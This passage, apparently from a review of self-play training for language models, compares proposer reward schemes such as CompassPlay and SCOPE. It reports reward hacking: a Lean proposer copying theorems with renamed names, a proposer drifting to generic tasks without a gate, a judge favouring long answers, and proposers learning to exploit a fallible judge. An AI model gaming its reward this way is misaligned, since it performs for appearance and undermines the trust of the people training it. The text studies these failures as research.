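|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver, and proposer paid for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver, and proposer paid by CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

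Most of the improvement came from practising on tasks with checked answers. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added about 2 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, though the solver-only version was run only once. CompassPlay's further gain of 1.5 points in coding is fairly consistent across three runs. Its gain of 2.7 points in mathematics is less certain, because its results varied by about that much between runs. CompassPlay also took a third more computing time.

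In Lean, the researchers had no separate reference problems, so they showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof as the reference. The proposer learned to copy the theorem with the names changed, which was the easiest way to match its gradient. By round 75, 96 percent of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies. The share fell below 0.5 percent when the researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original.

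With that correction, CompassPlay needed 40 percent less computing time than the difficulty reward to solve the same number of theorems. After 150 rounds, the totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323, with one run of each method. CompassPlay can steer a proposer away from pointless tasks, but only if somebody chooses a good reference and keeps the proposer from copying it.

### What could serve as a gate for essays, advice or policy?

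The execution gate checks only that a task has a definite answer, not whether the solver's answer is correct. Few questions about essays, advice or policy have a definite answer.

A gate might still check parts of such tasks. A program could check whether a policy's proposed budget adds up, but not whether the policy is wise. Designers could admit only advice questions whose outcomes they can observe later, such as whether a repair fixed a leaking tap, but many outcomes take years and have several causes. Several people could independently grade a few sample answers to an essay assignment, and the gate could admit the assignment only if their grades largely agreed. Copies of one model could do this more cheaply than human graders, but they might agree because they share the same bias.

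Some systems avoid tasks they cannot check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, discards any task whose completion it cannot verify and gives the proposer no reward for it. This keeps the training signal reliable, but by design the model practices only on tasks that can be verified.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at open-ended tasks. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. The judge is a fixed copy of the starting model. It rejects tasks that are unrelated to the article or that don't make clear which people or things they concern, then uses the article to list criteria for a good answer. The solver never sees the article and has to search for the information. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver meets half of the criteria.

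The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks before and after three rounds. The last column gives the results of training on about 9,000 curated prompts instead.

| Starting model | Before | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Without the gate, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 37.4, because the proposer drifted toward generic tasks that ignored the article but still led to middling grades. Without a penalty for long answers, the score fell to 32.8, because the judge graded longer answers higher. Both versions kept up with the full method for two rounds and fell behind only in the third. Kwan and colleagues stopped after three rounds, so the full method could also have weaknesses that had not yet appeared.

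The article serves much the same purpose as the executor in coding. When a smaller model wrote the criteria, it often left out specific facts from the article. Almost any answer on the topic could then meet the criteria, and the solver's average score dropped by 2.8 points. Changing the size of the model that applied the criteria made little difference. This suggests that SCOPE works by turning an open-ended task into a list of mostly factual checks. An answer can pass these checks and still be poor, as when an essay gets the names and dates right but argues badly. Another language model scored the benchmarks, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the new answers.

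Other researchers train the judge as well. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) updates a proposer, a solver and a judge together, and *J-Zero* (2026) also combines these three roles. A judge that improves could keep up with a better solver, but in Zhu and colleagues' self-grading experiments, updating an inaccurate grader along with the answers did much more damage than keeping it fixed.

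Bailey and colleagues hope that a gate need not be perfect, since people learn from problems they set themselves and often misjudge their own solutions. Pu and colleagues' results partly support this, because accuracy held up at a leak rate of 20 percent. However, those leaks were random, so the proposer could not learn which invalid programs would get through. A language-model judge makes the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, and a proposer trained against it can learn to write tasks that the judge wrongly accepts.
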